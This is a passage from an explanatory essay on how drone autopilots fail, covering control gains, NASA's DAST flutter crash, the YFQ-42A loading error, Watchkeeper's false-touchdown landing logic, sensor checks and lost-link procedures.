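The middle term removes errors that persist. Suppose the aircraft is heavier than the engineers assumed and needs one extra degree of nose-up to stay level. With only the first term, the autopilot supplies that degree only once the aircraft is ten metres too low, so the aircraft stays at that height. The middle term keeps growing until the error is gone. This works well in cruising flight, but just after take-off the aircraft may be too low to lose ten metres.

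### Overcorrection and the Ryan 147J

Raising kp also makes the remaining error smaller. In one of Åström and Murray's examples, the controlled quantity falls short of its target by 50% when kp is 1, 33% when it is 2 and 17% when it is 5. But the quantity also swings more with each increase, and when kp reaches 8 the loop becomes unstable: the swings no longer die away.

The trouble comes from delays in the sensor, the control-surface motor and the aircraft's own response. As a very crude example, suppose that once a second an autopilot moves an aircraft up or down by 1.2 times its height error. The table shows what happens when the aircraft starts ten metres too low, first with a current height reading and then with one that is a second old.

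| Time (seconds) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metres above or below the wanted height, no delay | −10 | +2 | −0.4 | +0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, with one second's delay | −10 | +2 | +14 | +11.6 | −5.2 | −19.1 | −12.9 | +10.1 | +25.5 |

With the delay, the autopilot keeps pushing the aircraft upwards after it has passed the right height, and each swing is larger than the one before. In this example, the swings die away at any gain below 2 without a delay, but only at gains below 1 with a one-second delay. The same gain can therefore be safe on one aircraft and disastrous on another that responds more slowly.

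Overcorrection may have destroyed the first Ryan 147J, a low-flying reconnaissance drone for the Vietnam War. Hush-Kit's *Drone War Vietnam*, an excerpt from a book by David Axe, reports that Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's drone reconnaissance, wanted Ryan's proposal within a day and the first aircraft within a month. Bob Schwanhausser, Ryan's drone manager, did not think it was a good idea. The company started from the 147G, a high-altitude drone whose big wing was less efficient at low altitude.

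On its first launch, off Point Mugu in California, the 147J began to porpoise, its nose rising and dipping in turn, and dived into the ocean. According to *Ryan RPVs* (2003), an unsigned web page, the technical representatives believed that the autopilot was overcorrecting for deviations from its preset height. This explanation fits the 147J's descent from the high-altitude 147G. Air is much denser near the sea, so at the same airspeed a given movement of the elevator produces much more force. A gain that suited the 147G could have been far too strong for the 147J. But neither account gives the gain settings, and Ryan's engineers may have changed them.

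The second launch, on 3 January 1966, nearly killed the crew of the DC-130 that carried the drones under its wings. The 147J pitched up as soon as it left its pylon and tore off the propeller of the outer right engine. It then passed over the wing, cut a hole in the fuselage and ripped away part of the tail. The drone's fuel exploded in a fireball so large that the pilot of a Navy chase aircraft reported the DC-130 lost. The crew landed safely, with the other right-hand engine at low power because its damaged propeller was vibrating.

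The technical representatives' explanation, which blamed the autopilot, applied only to the first crash. In this one the drone pitched up immediately, whereas a growing oscillation takes several swings to build up. A wrong elevator setting or the disturbed air beneath the DC-130's wing could have started the pitch-up, and the autopilot may have made it worse. According to Hush-Kit's excerpt, the first three 147Js all failed catastrophically in trials. The fourth made seven successful test flights and then five good missions over Vietnam in three months.

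### Half the gain on NASA's DAST

If the gain is too low, a naturally stable aircraft merely returns to its course slowly. An unstable aircraft needs a minimum gain to stay in the air at all. Let x be the size of a disturbance, a the rate at which it grows when nothing opposes it, and k the strength of the autopilot's correction. Then

dx/dt = (a − k) × x.

If a is 0.5 per second and k is 0.8, the disturbance shrinks by about a quarter every second. If someone mistakenly halves k to 0.4, the disturbance grows by about a tenth every second.

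NASA lost a drone in 1980 after a mistake of this kind. Its DAST programme (Drones for Aerodynamic and Structural Testing) studied flutter by fitting experimental wings to Navy Firebee II supersonic target drones. A wing bends and twists slightly in flight, and above a certain speed the twisting changes the lift in a way that increases the bending. This vibration, called flutter, draws energy from the air and can tear the wing off within seconds. Boeing built a wing with a flutter suppression system, which sensed the vibration with accelerometers and moved the ailerons, small surfaces on the wing, to oppose it. NASA planned to fly the drone faster than the speed at which flutter would start without the system.

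Merlin reconstructs the third flight, on 12 June 1980, from the investigation report. A B-52 bomber released the drone, and Tom McMurtry flew it from a ground cockpit through test points up to Mach 0.775, or 77.5% of the speed of sound. John Edwards, who was monitoring the wing from another room, cleared him to Mach 0.825. As the drone accelerated, Edwards told him to slow down, and McMurtry cut the throttle, but the right wing was already fluttering wildly. McMurtry dropped two weights from the wingtips, which was supposed to raise the speed at which flutter began. The flutter continued, and the wing broke up less than six seconds after the flutter started. When McMurtry sent the parachute command 15 seconds later, the air pressure on the drone was almost five times what the drag parachute was designed for. The main parachute did not open fully, and the drone crashed in the desert.

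The board found that the suppression system had been working at half its intended gain. The system was meant to multiply the accelerometer signal by 0.5, but Boeing's engineers included this factor twice when they converted the design into a block diagram, so the system multiplied the signal by 0.25. The error also produced misleading instrument readings that hid the approach of violent flutter.

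The drone should have survived this mistake, because NASA's specification required the system to work at anything from half to twice its nominal gain. However, analyses by Boeing and NASA with updated mathematical models predicted that the system would lack this safety margin in some of the flight conditions where the engineers were relying on it.

James Neher, the board's secretary and a member of NASA's local safety office, refused to sign the report. He thought the fuss over the half-gain error was distracting everyone from the larger problem of "recognizing during flight when catastrophe is imminent but preventable". He wanted a continuous display of the wing's damping, with lights and sounds to signal when the drone had to slow down immediately. The board's findings partly support him, because the heavy workload had delayed the damping calculations and the control room did not display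 the Mach number prominently. But the drone broke up less than six seconds after the first oscillations, so a useful warning would have had to come before the flutter began.

The end-to-end test that the board recommended seems more likely to have saved this drone. Engineers could have fed the accelerometers a known vibration on the ground and found that the ailerons moved only half as far as the design required. Merlin describes the opposite fault in a caption elsewhere in the book. Poor modelling had led engineers to overestimate their safety margins, and excessive gain then caused growing roll oscillations.

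### Weight, balance and speed

The DAST drone never received the gain its designers had chosen. Even when an autopilot has the intended gain, that gain can be wrong if the aircraft's speed, weight or balance differs from what the designers assumed.

Speed matters because the force on a control surface rises with the square of the airspeed. At twice the speed, the same elevator movement produces roughly four times the force, so the autopilot should move the elevator about a quarter as far. Weight matters because a heavier aircraft accelerates less under the same force. The centre of gravity, the point where the aircraft would balance, determines how much leverage the tail has and whether the aircraft tends to right itself after a gust.

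All of these values change during a flight as the aircraft burns fuel, drops weapons and changes speed. Small changes made to the aircraft on the ground also matter. For aircraft with an empty weight between 5,000 and 50,000 pounds, *Weight and Balance*, a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's handbook for pilots, treats an addition as negligible only if it weighs two pounds or less.

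A hypothetical drone illustrates how much a loading error matters. It weighs 3,000 kilograms, takes off at 70 metres per second, and has its centre of gravity 4.00 metres behind the nose. The ground crew load an extra 300 kilograms 5.10 metres behind the nose, and nobody enters the change into the autopilot.

The lift on the drone is

L = ½ × ρ × V² × S × C,

where L is lift, ρ is the density of the air, V is the airspeed and S is the wing area. C is the lift coefficient, a number that depends on the shape of the wing and its angle to the oncoming air. In level flight, lift must equal weight. The drone is now 10% heavier, so if ρ, S and C stay the same, V² has to rise by 10%. V then rises by a factor of √1.10 ≈ 1.049, or about 5%, from 70 to just over 73 metres per second.

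If the autopilot tries to lift off at 70 metres per second with the usual nose angle, the wings support only 91% of the drone's weight. Raising the nose further adds lift, but it also adds drag and brings the wing closer to a stall, in which the airflow separates from the wing and much of the lift disappears. According to the FAA, too much weight raises the take-off and stalling speeds and slows the climb, and the first signs of overloading usually appear during take-off.

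The extra load also moves the centre of gravity. Its new position is

(3,000 × 4.00 + 300 × 5.10) / 3,300 = 4.10 metres

behind the nose, a shift of ten centimetres. Whether this is dangerous depends on the neutral point, the place where the extra lift acts when a gust tips the nose up. Suppose it is 4.05 metres behind the nose and a gust adds 1,000 newtons of lift. With the original load, the extra lift acts five centimetres behind the centre of gravity, so it lifts the tail and turns the nose back down with a moment of 50 newton-metres. With the new load, it acts five centimetres in front of the centre of gravity and turns the nose further up with the same moment. The nose rises, the wing produces still more lift, and the movement feeds itself. Ten centimetres have made a stable aircraft unstable.

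An autopilot can fly an unstable aircraft if its engineers know about the instability and design for it. Lockheed's engineers studied moving the L-1011 airliner's centre of gravity backwards because this saved up to 2% of its fuel. *L-1011 Testing with Relaxed Static Stability* (Rising and Henke, 1983) reports that beyond a certain point the aircraft needed an automatic pitch control system to keep its handling acceptable. In the imaginary drone, the autopilot's gains are set for a stable aircraft, and it has no information that the aircraft has become unstable.

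### The YFQ-42A crash

On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A, a jet drone designed to accompany crewed fighters, crashed shortly after taking off from a California desert airport owned by its maker, General Atomics. The type had first flown the previous August. The company's *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026), issued the same day, reported no injuries and a temporary halt to flight tests. In the statement, company spokesman C. Mark Brinkley said that safeguards had "worked as intended", but did not describe them.

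On 21 May, General Atomics attributed the crash, which had destroyed the drone, to "an autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft" (*YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing*, 2026). The company changed the software, and technical authorities approved the changes after a joint review with the Air Force. Brinkley told reporters that flights had resumed the day before the announcement, according to Defense One's *General Atomics resumes drone-wingman flights after mishap*. The halt had lasted just over six weeks.

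The stated fault is in the autopilot, the same kind of system that failed on DASH and probably on the first 147J. Nothing in these statements suggests a fault in the mission autonomy software, which Air & Space Forces Magazine reports is being developed by Shield AI and Collins Aerospace.

*General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (Trimble, 2026) gives more detail from an interview at the Berlin air show with David Alexander, the president of General Atomics' aircraft division. The company's standard autopilot has flown close to 700,000 sorties and 9.3 million hours, but on long-endurance drones that do not manoeuvre hard. The YFQ-42A has a new one, which Alexander called "more of a fighter autopilot", designed to make tight turns without overstressing the airframe. It had made only about 43 flights. "There was an issue with it," he said. "We found it, we fixed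 it." He added that the customer wanted the company to move quickly.

Those 9.3 million hours are therefore weak evidence about the autopilot that failed. The 43 flights may all have taken place before the crash or may include later ones, but either way the company had little experience with the new design.

Trimble describes the new autopilot as a "non-linear inversion" design. This kind of autopilot starts with the motion it is supposed to produce, such as a certain rate of turn, and works backwards through the model's equations to find the control-surface movements that should produce it, whereas the control law at the start of this section multiplies an error by a gain. Engineers like inversion because one set of equations can cover a wide range of speeds and manoeuvres. But the equations must include how strongly the aircraft resists rotation and how much leverage its control surfaces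 have, and both depend on the amount and position of the weight on board. Feedback can partly correct for errors in these values if there is enough time and height.

Alexander also said that the autopilot limits its own commands to protect the aircraft, and that these limits have to change with speed, which "gets really complicated". A wrong weight could also make these limits wrong. A heavier aircraft stalls at a higher speed, so a limit calculated for a lighter one could let the nose rise too high.

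General Atomics has not published enough to show which of these things happened. It has not said how large the error was, whether the autopilot's figure for the drone's weight was too high or too low, or whether the wrong values came from a sensor, a stored table or a formula. It has released no telemetry and no account of the drone's last seconds. The example of the 3,000-kilogram drone with the misplaced load illustrates the physics but does not reconstruct the crash.

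NASA's investigators traced the DAST loss to a single factor of 0.5 in a diagram, and outsiders can check their reasoning and read the objections of the man who would not sign. Outsiders have only one sentence and an interview to explain the YFQ-42A crash. The Air Force's part in the review makes the stated cause more credible than it would be from the company alone, but the Air Force also has an interest in the programme and has defended the crash as an acceptable test risk.

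The crash did not delay the programme for long. On 18 June, four weeks after General Atomics announced the return to flight, the Air Force awarded its first production contracts for such drones to the company and its competitor Anduril (Scanlon, 2026, *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril*). By late September, the Air Force had taken delivery of a new FQ-42, now called Vengeance, at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada (Singsit, 2026, *USAF receives FQ-42 Vengeance as CCA programme advances*).

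In November a YFQ-42A fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile from its internal weapons bay over the China Lake range in California (D'Urso, 2026, *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay*). The target was digital (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*). When a missile leaves the bay, the aircraft instantly becomes lighter and its centre of gravity may move, so the test presumably also exercised the part of the autopilot that had failed in April.

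## When sensors or mission data are wrong

The DAST and YFQ-42A crashes both began with wrong numbers about the aircraft itself. An autopilot also relies on information about the aircraft's situation, including its height, its airspeed, and whether it is cruising, landing or already on the runway. In 2014 and 2015, Britain lost two Watchkeeper surveillance drones because their flight computers registered a landing while the aircraft were still in the air. The computers then pushed the nose down, which was the next step in the landing program.

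Watchkeeper was a propeller-driven drone, 6.5 metres long, that the British Army flew for reconnaissance. The French company Thales ran the programme, and the Israeli company Elbit designed the aircraft. Operators sent commands, such as an order to land, and the flight computer moved the control surfaces. The landing was automatic, not autonomous. The Defence Safety Authority's *Watchkeeper 006* (2016), a military panel's inquiry into the second crash, gives the fullest account of the landing sequence.

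### Several readings, one height

Engineers call it sensor fusion when software combines readings from several sensors into one estimate. A common method gives more weight to the more accurate sensor:

h = (h₁/σ₁² + h₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Here h₁ and h₂ are the two readings, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the sensors' typical errors. Suppose a barometer reads 100 metres with a typical error of 6 metres, and a satellite receiver reads 106 metres with a typical error of 3 metres. The satellite reading gets four times the weight, so the estimate is 104.8 metres. Its typical error is about 2.7 metres, which is smaller than either sensor's.

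The method assumes that the errors are random, independent and about as large as the engineers expected. If the satellite receiver fails and reports zero, the same formula gives a height of 20 metres. The software therefore has to reject bad readings before it averages them.

Watchkeeper could take its height from air pressure, satellites, a radar beside the runway or two laser altimeters under the fuselage. Its flight computer chose among them mostly by phase of flight: air pressure on the way to and from the mission area, the radar or satellites during the landing, and the lasers for a final correction near the runway. The software also used height to work out the phase of flight, so its choice of height sensor depended on height itself.

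### The landing sequence

Programmers often describe such a sequence as a state machine. The software is in one state at a time and moves to the next when a set condition is met. A normal Watchkeeper landing went through six states.

| State | What the aircraft did | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Standby | Flew the circuit at about 65 knots | It reached the Connect Point, the last waypoint of the planned route |
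| Intercept | Lowered its flaps, slowed to about 55 knots and adjusted its height | It was close enough to a descent path of 3 degrees |
| Approach | Followed that path down | It was 7 metres above the runway |
| Semi-flare | Halved the descent angle and lined up with the runway | The software registered that it was on the ground |
| Ground contact | Pushed its nose down to press the nose wheel onto the runway, and idled the engine | One second passed |
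| Free roll | Rolled into a cable across the runway | The cable stopped it |

The change from semi-flare to ground contact is the most dangerous step, because the aircraft then pushes its nose down, which helps it steer on a runway but causes a crash if it is still a few metres up. Watchkeeper's forerunner, the Hermes 450, detected the ground with a mechanical switch on its main landing gear. Thales told the panel that some of these switches had failed, and Watchkeeper also had to use rough airstrips, where damage was more likely. The company therefore left the switch out and had the software detect touchdown from the aircraft's motion. Watchkeeper still had a switch on its nose wheel, which kept the radar and targeting laser from operating on the ground, but the flight computer did not use it to decide whether the aircraft had landed.

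The software started looking for a touchdown when the laser altimeters read less than one metre for a tenth of a second. The panel calls this opening the "ground touch window". The software then registered a touchdown if, for another tenth of a second,

a − q > 7,

where a is the change in vertical acceleration in metres per second squared, and q is the rate at which the nose is rising in degrees per second. When the main wheels hit the runway they push the aircraft upwards, so a is positive. The nose then drops, so q is negative. With a at 4 and q at −5, the result is 9, and the software registers a touchdown. But the nose can also drop quickly in flight. If q is −12, the result exceeds 7 even when a is −4, the opposite of the jolt that a runway gives.

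After a touchdown, the software checked for a bounce. Once the bounce ended, the software set the aircraft's status to "on ground", and the status then stayed fixed.

The software would abort the landing and climb away under any of about twenty conditions. One condition, meant to catch a missed touchdown, was that the aircraft had not reached free roll within 2.8 seconds of the window opening. Crews could switch off many of the aborts individually, or select master override to switch off all of them except the crew's own abort button.

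### October 2014: a gust over a wet runway

The first of the two drones, WK031, crashed at West Wales Airport, near Aberporth, on 16 October 2014. A civilian crew was flying it for training and decided to land after 90 minutes, with thunderstorms forecast. According to FlightGlobal's account of the inquiry, the crew worried about how the laser altimeters would perform over a wet runway, which can reflect the beam misleadingly. Conflicting height readings would have made the software abort the landing, so the crew overrode that check and then selected master override.

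Master override also changed how the software detected the ground. If the lasers appeared faulty, the software stopped using them and opened the ground touch window at 20 metres instead of one. This allowed for errors in the satellite height, which could otherwise have kept the window closed during a real landing. But at Watchkeeper's normal speed and descent angles, an aircraft takes roughly 18 seconds to descend from 20 metres and less than two seconds from one metre, so the software had about ten times as long to mistake a movement in the air for a touchdown.

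A gust moved WK031 while it was still 10 to 15 feet up, and the computer registered a landing, pushed the nose down and flew the aircraft into the ground. The ground station also indicated to the crew that the aircraft had landed, and they learned of the accident from a "crash" call on the airport's radio. They then tried to cut the engine, without effect.

The *Service Inquiry into the Watchkeeper (WK031) Unmanned Air Vehicle (UAV) accident* (2016) found that the flight computer had worked "as designed but not as intended". Air Marshal Dick Garwood, head of the Defence Safety Authority, called the logic "not fit for purpose" in a comment quoted in International Business Times' *Oops! Multi-million pound UK Army surveillance drone crashed due to computer glitch*. The ministry published the inquiry's report on 12 August 2016, nine months after the same logic had destroyed another aircraft.

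### November 2015: on the ground at 325 feet

WK006, a Watchkeeper drone, took off in fog from Boscombe Down, in southern England, on the morning of 2 November 2015. The flight was practice for two soldiers who had just finished their Watchkeeper course. When the aircraft returned in the afternoon, the cloud base was below 100 feet. The landing radar was out of order, so the aircraft had to rely on satellites to measure its height.

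The panel used the flight computer's data to time each step to a fraction of a second. On the first approach, the lasers came on at the Connect Point, about 110 metres up, and read 0.53 and 0.85 metres because they were working properly but measuring the distance to the cloud just below. The ground touch window opened, the software detected no touchdown, and 2.8 seconds later it aborted the landing. On the second approach, the software registered a touchdown and a bounce before the time limit again forced an abort.

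The crew then selected master override. On the third approach the lasers read 0.34 and 0.94 metres at the Connect Point, and the window opened again. The aircraft was above its descent path, so the autopilot lowered the nose to reach it, at up to 12 degrees per second. That rate satisfied the touchdown formula, and the software registered a bounce. About two seconds later the bounce seemed to end, and the software then fixed the aircraft's status as "on ground" at 325 feet. The time limit had expired in the meantime, but master override prevented an abort.

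For the next 57 seconds WK006 flew a normal approach while its computer registered it as on the ground. At 136 feet the software detected that the laser readings did not match each other or the satellite height. It stopped using both lasers but did not cancel the "on ground" status they had helped to produce. At 23 feet the software entered its semi-flare state. The condition for leaving that state was already met, so it switched to ground contact a twentieth of a second later. The tail pushed the nose down, and the aircraft hit the runway at an angle of 35 degrees. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was beyond economical repair.

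The panel named three causes: the cloud, the use of laser height at the Connect Point, and the flawed logic. Its criticism of the laser altimeters' role is convincing. Their manufacturer rated them as effective from 1 to 50 metres, so at 110 metres they were unlikely to measure the true height, and any reading they produced probably came from something else. It was sensible to switch them on there for a self-test, but not to let their readings open the window.

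The panel addressed many of its recommendations to the ministry's Unmanned Air Systems Team, which managed the project. It told the team to change the software so that post-landing actions could not begin in the air, and to search for every other way the software could register a false touchdown. It also asked for weather limits based on test evidence and a full description of the landing logic for crews.

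### What the crews understood

Without master override, WK006 would probably have aborted a third time and remained intact. The panel considered the override premature. The drone had taken off with fuel for about 14 hours and had been flying for less than five, so the crew could have waited for better weather or asked for advice.

But the crew had little information to warn them. On each approach their screens showed "land status timeout". The message meant that the software had started looking for the runway at 110 metres, but the crew's documents didn't adequately explain this. After the first abort they ordered the aircraft to land again, expecting it to rejoin the approach, but it turned towards the start of the landing route.

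The manuals described Watchkeeper as an all-weather system. The checklist procedure for landing through low cloud required crews to switch off the ground-proximity abort, because cloud at the Connect Point often triggered it falsely. The labels of two overrides were swapped, so crews had to select "altitude deviation" to suppress a ground-proximity warning. Thales had restricted its own landings in cloud at West Wales since 2013 but had not told the Army's crews or the ministry's airworthiness officials.

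The director general of the Defence Safety Authority (2016), commenting on the inquiry, put much of the blame on a lack of aviation experience around the programme. There is a good deal of evidence for this, since the officer supervising flying that day was not qualified on Watchkeeper and the unit's records were too poor to show whether the captain was in current practice. But inexperience does not explain the override very well, because flying the aircraft would not have taught anyone how the software detected the ground. The civilian crew of WK031 had made the same choice a year earlier. At Boscombe Down, the crew discussed the third approach with the official who had authorised the flight, a contractor with 435 hours on Watchkeeper, and he did not stop them.

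The investigators could read Elbit's specification only under the companies' supervision, and the director general wrote that they never understood the system well enough to say whether other conditions could cause a false touchdown.

The ministry had also received a warning about the software, in safety advice from the panel that investigated the first crash. The project team treated the matter as one of capability rather than safety, because an aircraft that failed in this way would probably hit the runway and the weather seemed unlikely to recur. Thales suggested changing the altimeters, altering touchdown detection under master override, or fitting a physical switch to the wheels. It then waited for the project team, which was waiting for the inquiry's report. The team was right that the danger to people was low, but it had prepared for another gust, and in the second crash a routine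 manoeuvre had the same effect.

### Reasonable rules in combination

Nearly every rule behind these crashes had a sensible purpose. The window kept the software from registering touchdowns in ordinary flight. Combining acceleration with pitch rate helped it recognise a soft landing. Master override was for emergencies, such as a drone running out of fuel in bad weather, when another abort would be more dangerous than a rough landing. The low-cloud procedure dealt with a known false alarm.

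Switching off an alarm was dangerous because the software kept using the reading that had triggered it. The crew of WK006 suppressed the ground-proximity abort because they judged that the lasers were only detecting cloud, but the software still used those laser readings to open the window.

Testing every combination would have been hard. The inquiry lists eleven overrides, which can be on or off in 2¹¹ = 2,048 ways, before anyone varies the weather, the route or the state of the radar. But somebody should have simulated a landing through cloud with master override on, because the manuals called the drone all-weather and master override was there for approaches that the software would otherwise abandon.

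Certification gave little protection either. Watchkeeper's flight software met its specification and had the second-highest of four safety integrity ratings, but such a rating gives some confidence only that the code does what was specified.

### Blocked airspeed sensing

A drone measures its airspeed with a pitot probe, a tube that faces into the oncoming air. The pressure in the tube exceeds the pressure of the surrounding air by

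p = ½ × ρ × V²,

where ρ and V are again air density and airspeed. The differences are tiny. Near sea level, p is about 685 pascals at 65 knots and 490 pascals at 55 knots. The gap between them equals the pressure under two centimetres of water, so a little moisture in the wrong place matters.

A sealed tube is worse. Suppose ice traps the pressure inside while the drone flies at 65 knots, and the drone then climbs 30 metres. The outside pressure falls by about 360 pascals while the pressure in the tube stays the same, so the indicated speed rises to 80 knots. An autopilot holding 65 knots will slow the aircraft, possibly until the wing stalls.

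On 3 February 2017 another Watchkeeper, WK042, stalled and fell into Cardigan Bay. Cambrian News reports that it was testing a new ice-detection system, and that investigators blamed moisture in one of its pitot sensors. Janes, a defence publisher, blames icing. Either could have distorted the airspeed reading, and a falsely high reading would be the simplest explanation for the stall. A search of the seabed found no wreckage, though fragments were later found on the shore.

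The Defence Safety Authority's *Loss of Watchkeeper (WK042) Unmanned Air Vehicle over Cardigan Bay* (2019) describes flight software meant to keep the aircraft within safe limits. If such software receives a false airspeed, it can push the aircraft towards the stall it is supposed to prevent. The WK006 inquiry says that Watchkeeper carried two pitot probes of different makes, which is better than two identical ones. But if the probes disagree, that alone does not show which one is wrong.

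Seven weeks later, on 24 March, the Army lost WK043 over the same bay, as the Defence Safety Authority's *Loss of Watchkeeper (WK043) Unmanned Air Vehicle over Cardigan Bay* (2019) records. This time the weather was fair. According to Morning Star's *IT glitch caused fourth army drone crash near Welsh village, report finds*, soldiers under instruction from Thales lost the drone 20 minutes into a training flight. The inquiry blamed a computer failure and found that inadequate training had contributed. Janes adds that the failure had disabled a back-up component. This crash seems to have had little to do with sensors.

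The two 2019 inquiries recommended more than 50 modifications to Watchkeeper, along with changes to procedures. Lieutenant General Richard Felton, who had succeeded Garwood, saw common themes in these crashes and in a fifth still under investigation. In a passage quoted by Janes, he criticised Thales and the ministry for not fully understanding how Watchkeeper worked and for giving its crews "a disproportionate level of complexity". The inquiry into WK006 had made much the same complaint three years earlier.

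### Wrong numbers in the mission plan

A drone can also receive bad information before it takes off. Its mission plan is a file of waypoints, heights, speeds and instructions, which the software treats as what the operators want. If the plan contains an error, the autopilot can wreck the aircraft by following it exactly.

The planned route contributed to the loss of WK006. The software counted a waypoint as reached once the aircraft was within a certain distance of it, and that distance grew with ground speed. It therefore counted the Connect Point as reached about 300 metres early, while the drone was still above the descent path, and the drone had to lower its nose sharply. A route that brought it in at the right height would have needed a gentler manoeuvre, and the formula might not have registered a touchdown. The panel recommended advising crews on how to take this into account when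 planning routes.

A mistake in a mission plan can be hard to catch. Suppose that planning software stores a speed for every waypoint and copies the previous value unless someone changes it. A taxiway waypoint after landing could then inherit the approach speed of 40 metres per second instead of a taxi speed of 4. The software checks that every speed lies between 0 and 100, and it accepts 40, which is suitable for most of the flight. The drone accelerates along the taxiway and reaches a bend with a radius of 20 metres. Following the bend requires a sideways acceleration equal to the speed squared divided by the radius, or 1,600/20 = 80 metres per second squared, which is more than eight times gravity. Tyres on dry concrete can provide about a tenth of that, so the drone leaves the taxiway.

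The speed is reasonable by itself and absurd only in that place. A useful check would have to compare the two, and somebody would have to think of it beforehand. Watchkeeper's ground computer, for example, compared flight commands with the terrain, the permitted airspace and the distance to emergency landing sites. These checks suit an aircraft in the air, but they would not catch a bad taxi speed.

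### Plausibility checks and false alarms

A plausibility check tests whether a reading could be true. The simplest version sets a minimum and a maximum, but this would not have helped WK006, because a laser height of half a metre is normal during a landing. Another version detects impossible jumps, such as a fall of 100 metres in a tenth of a second. This would not have helped either, because the lasers came on at the Connect Point and there was no earlier reading to compare.

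Comparing the two lasers with each other could have helped, because on the first approach their readings differed by 32 centimetres and the software's limit was 20. But the software apparently applied this limit only later in the approach, and in any case two similar sensors measuring the same cloud might well have given matching readings. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause disables several supposedly independent backups at once.

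Sensors that work in different ways are less likely to fail together. Cloud that reflects a laser does not change the air pressure or the satellite signal, and the pressure and satellite readings both put WK006 more than 100 metres up. The software already had a rule that laser height and satellite height should agree to within 5%, which at the Connect Point would have allowed a difference of five or six metres. The lasers were wrong by about 110 metres, but the panel found that the software did not compare the two heights when it first used the lasers. Airspeed can be checked in a similar way. If a pitot probe shows 80 knots in still air and the satellites show a ground speed of 65, something is wrong with the probe. Satellite signals are open to interference, however, so they cannot be relied on to settle every disagreement between sensors.

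These comparisons produce false alarms, because healthy sensors also disagree a little. Take the barometer and satellite receiver from the earlier example, with typical errors of 6 and 3 metres. The typical difference between them is √(6² + 3²) ≈ 6.7 metres. If the software aborts whenever they differ by more than twice that, about 13 metres, it will reject roughly 4.6% of good comparisons, assuming that the errors follow the usual bell curve. With ten independent comparisons per approach, the chance of a needless abort is

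1 − 0.954¹⁰ ≈ 38%.

Raising the limit to 20 metres, three times the typical difference, cuts this to about 3%. But the software would then accept many errors of 15 metres, and Watchkeeper began its final manoeuvre at seven metres.

Each abort also sends the drone round again with less fuel, and crews soon learn to distrust a warning that is usually wrong. This had already happened with Watchkeeper's ground-proximity abort, which cloud set off so often that switching it off became part of the landing checklist. A better response to a doubtful laser reading would have been to ignore the lasers, cancel any conclusion drawn from them and continue using the satellite-derived height, which was accurate to well within a metre during the last seconds of WK006's flight.

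## When the radio link or the hand-over between operators fails

A Watchkeeper crew could press an abort button while the drone was in the air. But once the radio link fails, the operator can do nothing, and the drone has only the instructions stored in it beforehand.

### What a drone does when commands stop

In a typical lost-link procedure, the drone detects that it has lost the signal, waits, climbs or circles, flies a stored route, and then lands or ends its flight. Each step is based on an assumption about what has gone wrong.

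The software uses a timer to detect silence on the link. The ground station sends messages many times a second, even when the operator is not touching the stick, and each valid message restarts the timer. If the timer reaches a set limit, the software treats the link as lost. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, part of the manual for an open-source autopilot, advises keeping this limit short because the aircraft follows the last stick position until the limit expires. A drone flying at 60 metres per second in a 30-degree bank turns about 5 degrees every second, so it would turn more than 50 degrees during ten seconds of silence. Because the timer detects only silence, it keeps restarting if a console freezes while its transmitter repeats the last command, and the lost-link procedure never begins.

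The drone then waits, because most interruptions are short. PX4 keeps the aircraft in a holding pattern during this delay, and the manual suggests a longer delay for long-range flights, where the signal may come and go. Suppose that a link drops out ten times an hour for an average of two seconds, and that long dropouts become rarer in the usual exponential way. The number per hour that last longer than T seconds is then

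10 × e^(−T/2).

If the drone waits 5 seconds before treating the link as lost, it abandons its mission needlessly about 0.8 times an hour. If it waits 15 seconds, this happens about once in 180 hours. But at 60 metres per second, it flies 900 metres in those 15 seconds. A holding pattern that is safe over the sea also may not be safe in a valley.

Climbing can restore the link because radio waves of the kind most drones use travel in nearly straight lines. Over flat ground, a station can reach an aircraft at a distance of roughly

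d ≈ 4.1 × √h,

where d is in kilometres and h is the aircraft's height in metres. At 300 metres the limit is about 71 kilometres, and at 3,000 metres it is about 225. Climbing works if a hill or the horizon has blocked the signal, the engine is running and the sky above is clear. It does not repair a broken receiver, and over a battlefield it makes the drone easier to detect.

The stored route works only if the drone can determine its position and the route is still suitable. Air traffic controllers also need to know what the drone will do. George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology*, a project with the research organisation MITRE, noted that manufacturers and operators used different procedures, which made flights harder to predict. The FAA's *UAS Lost Link*, a notice to American air traffic staff, covers transponder code 7400, a partial remedy that marks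 a drone on the controller's screen as having lost its link but does not show which way it will turn.

At the end of the route, the drone may land if it can do so by itself and the runway is free. Somebody has to decide in advance where it should crash if it can't land. CFI Notebook, a reference site for flight instructors, lists planned termination points among the minimum contents of a lost-link plan. The digital-rights group EFF has published a mission document for the Shadow, an American reconnaissance drone. It names a single "Lost-Link Holding and Ditch Point", so the drone waits over the place where it may have to come down.

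When several failures occur at once, PX4 takes the most severe of the programmed actions. For example, if one failure calls for a return home and another for a landing, the aircraft lands. This rule is sensible for a survey drone over farmland, but if a military drone lands behind enemy lines, the enemy can capture it.

### The Battle of Palmdale

In the 1950s the US Navy converted surplus Hellcats, propeller-driven fighters from the Second World War, into radio-controlled targets. On 16 August 1956 one of them took off from Point Mugu, on the Californian coast, for a missile test. *The Battle of Palmdale*, published by a team of crash-site researchers called the X-Hunters, gives the fullest account. The team's founders, Tony Moore and Peter Merlin, found the wreck in 1997. Merlin also wrote the NASA casebook that describes the DAST crash.

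The Hellcat took off at 11:34 a.m. and climbed out over the Pacific. When controllers tried to steer it towards the target area, it did not respond. It made a climbing turn to the southeast, towards Los Angeles.

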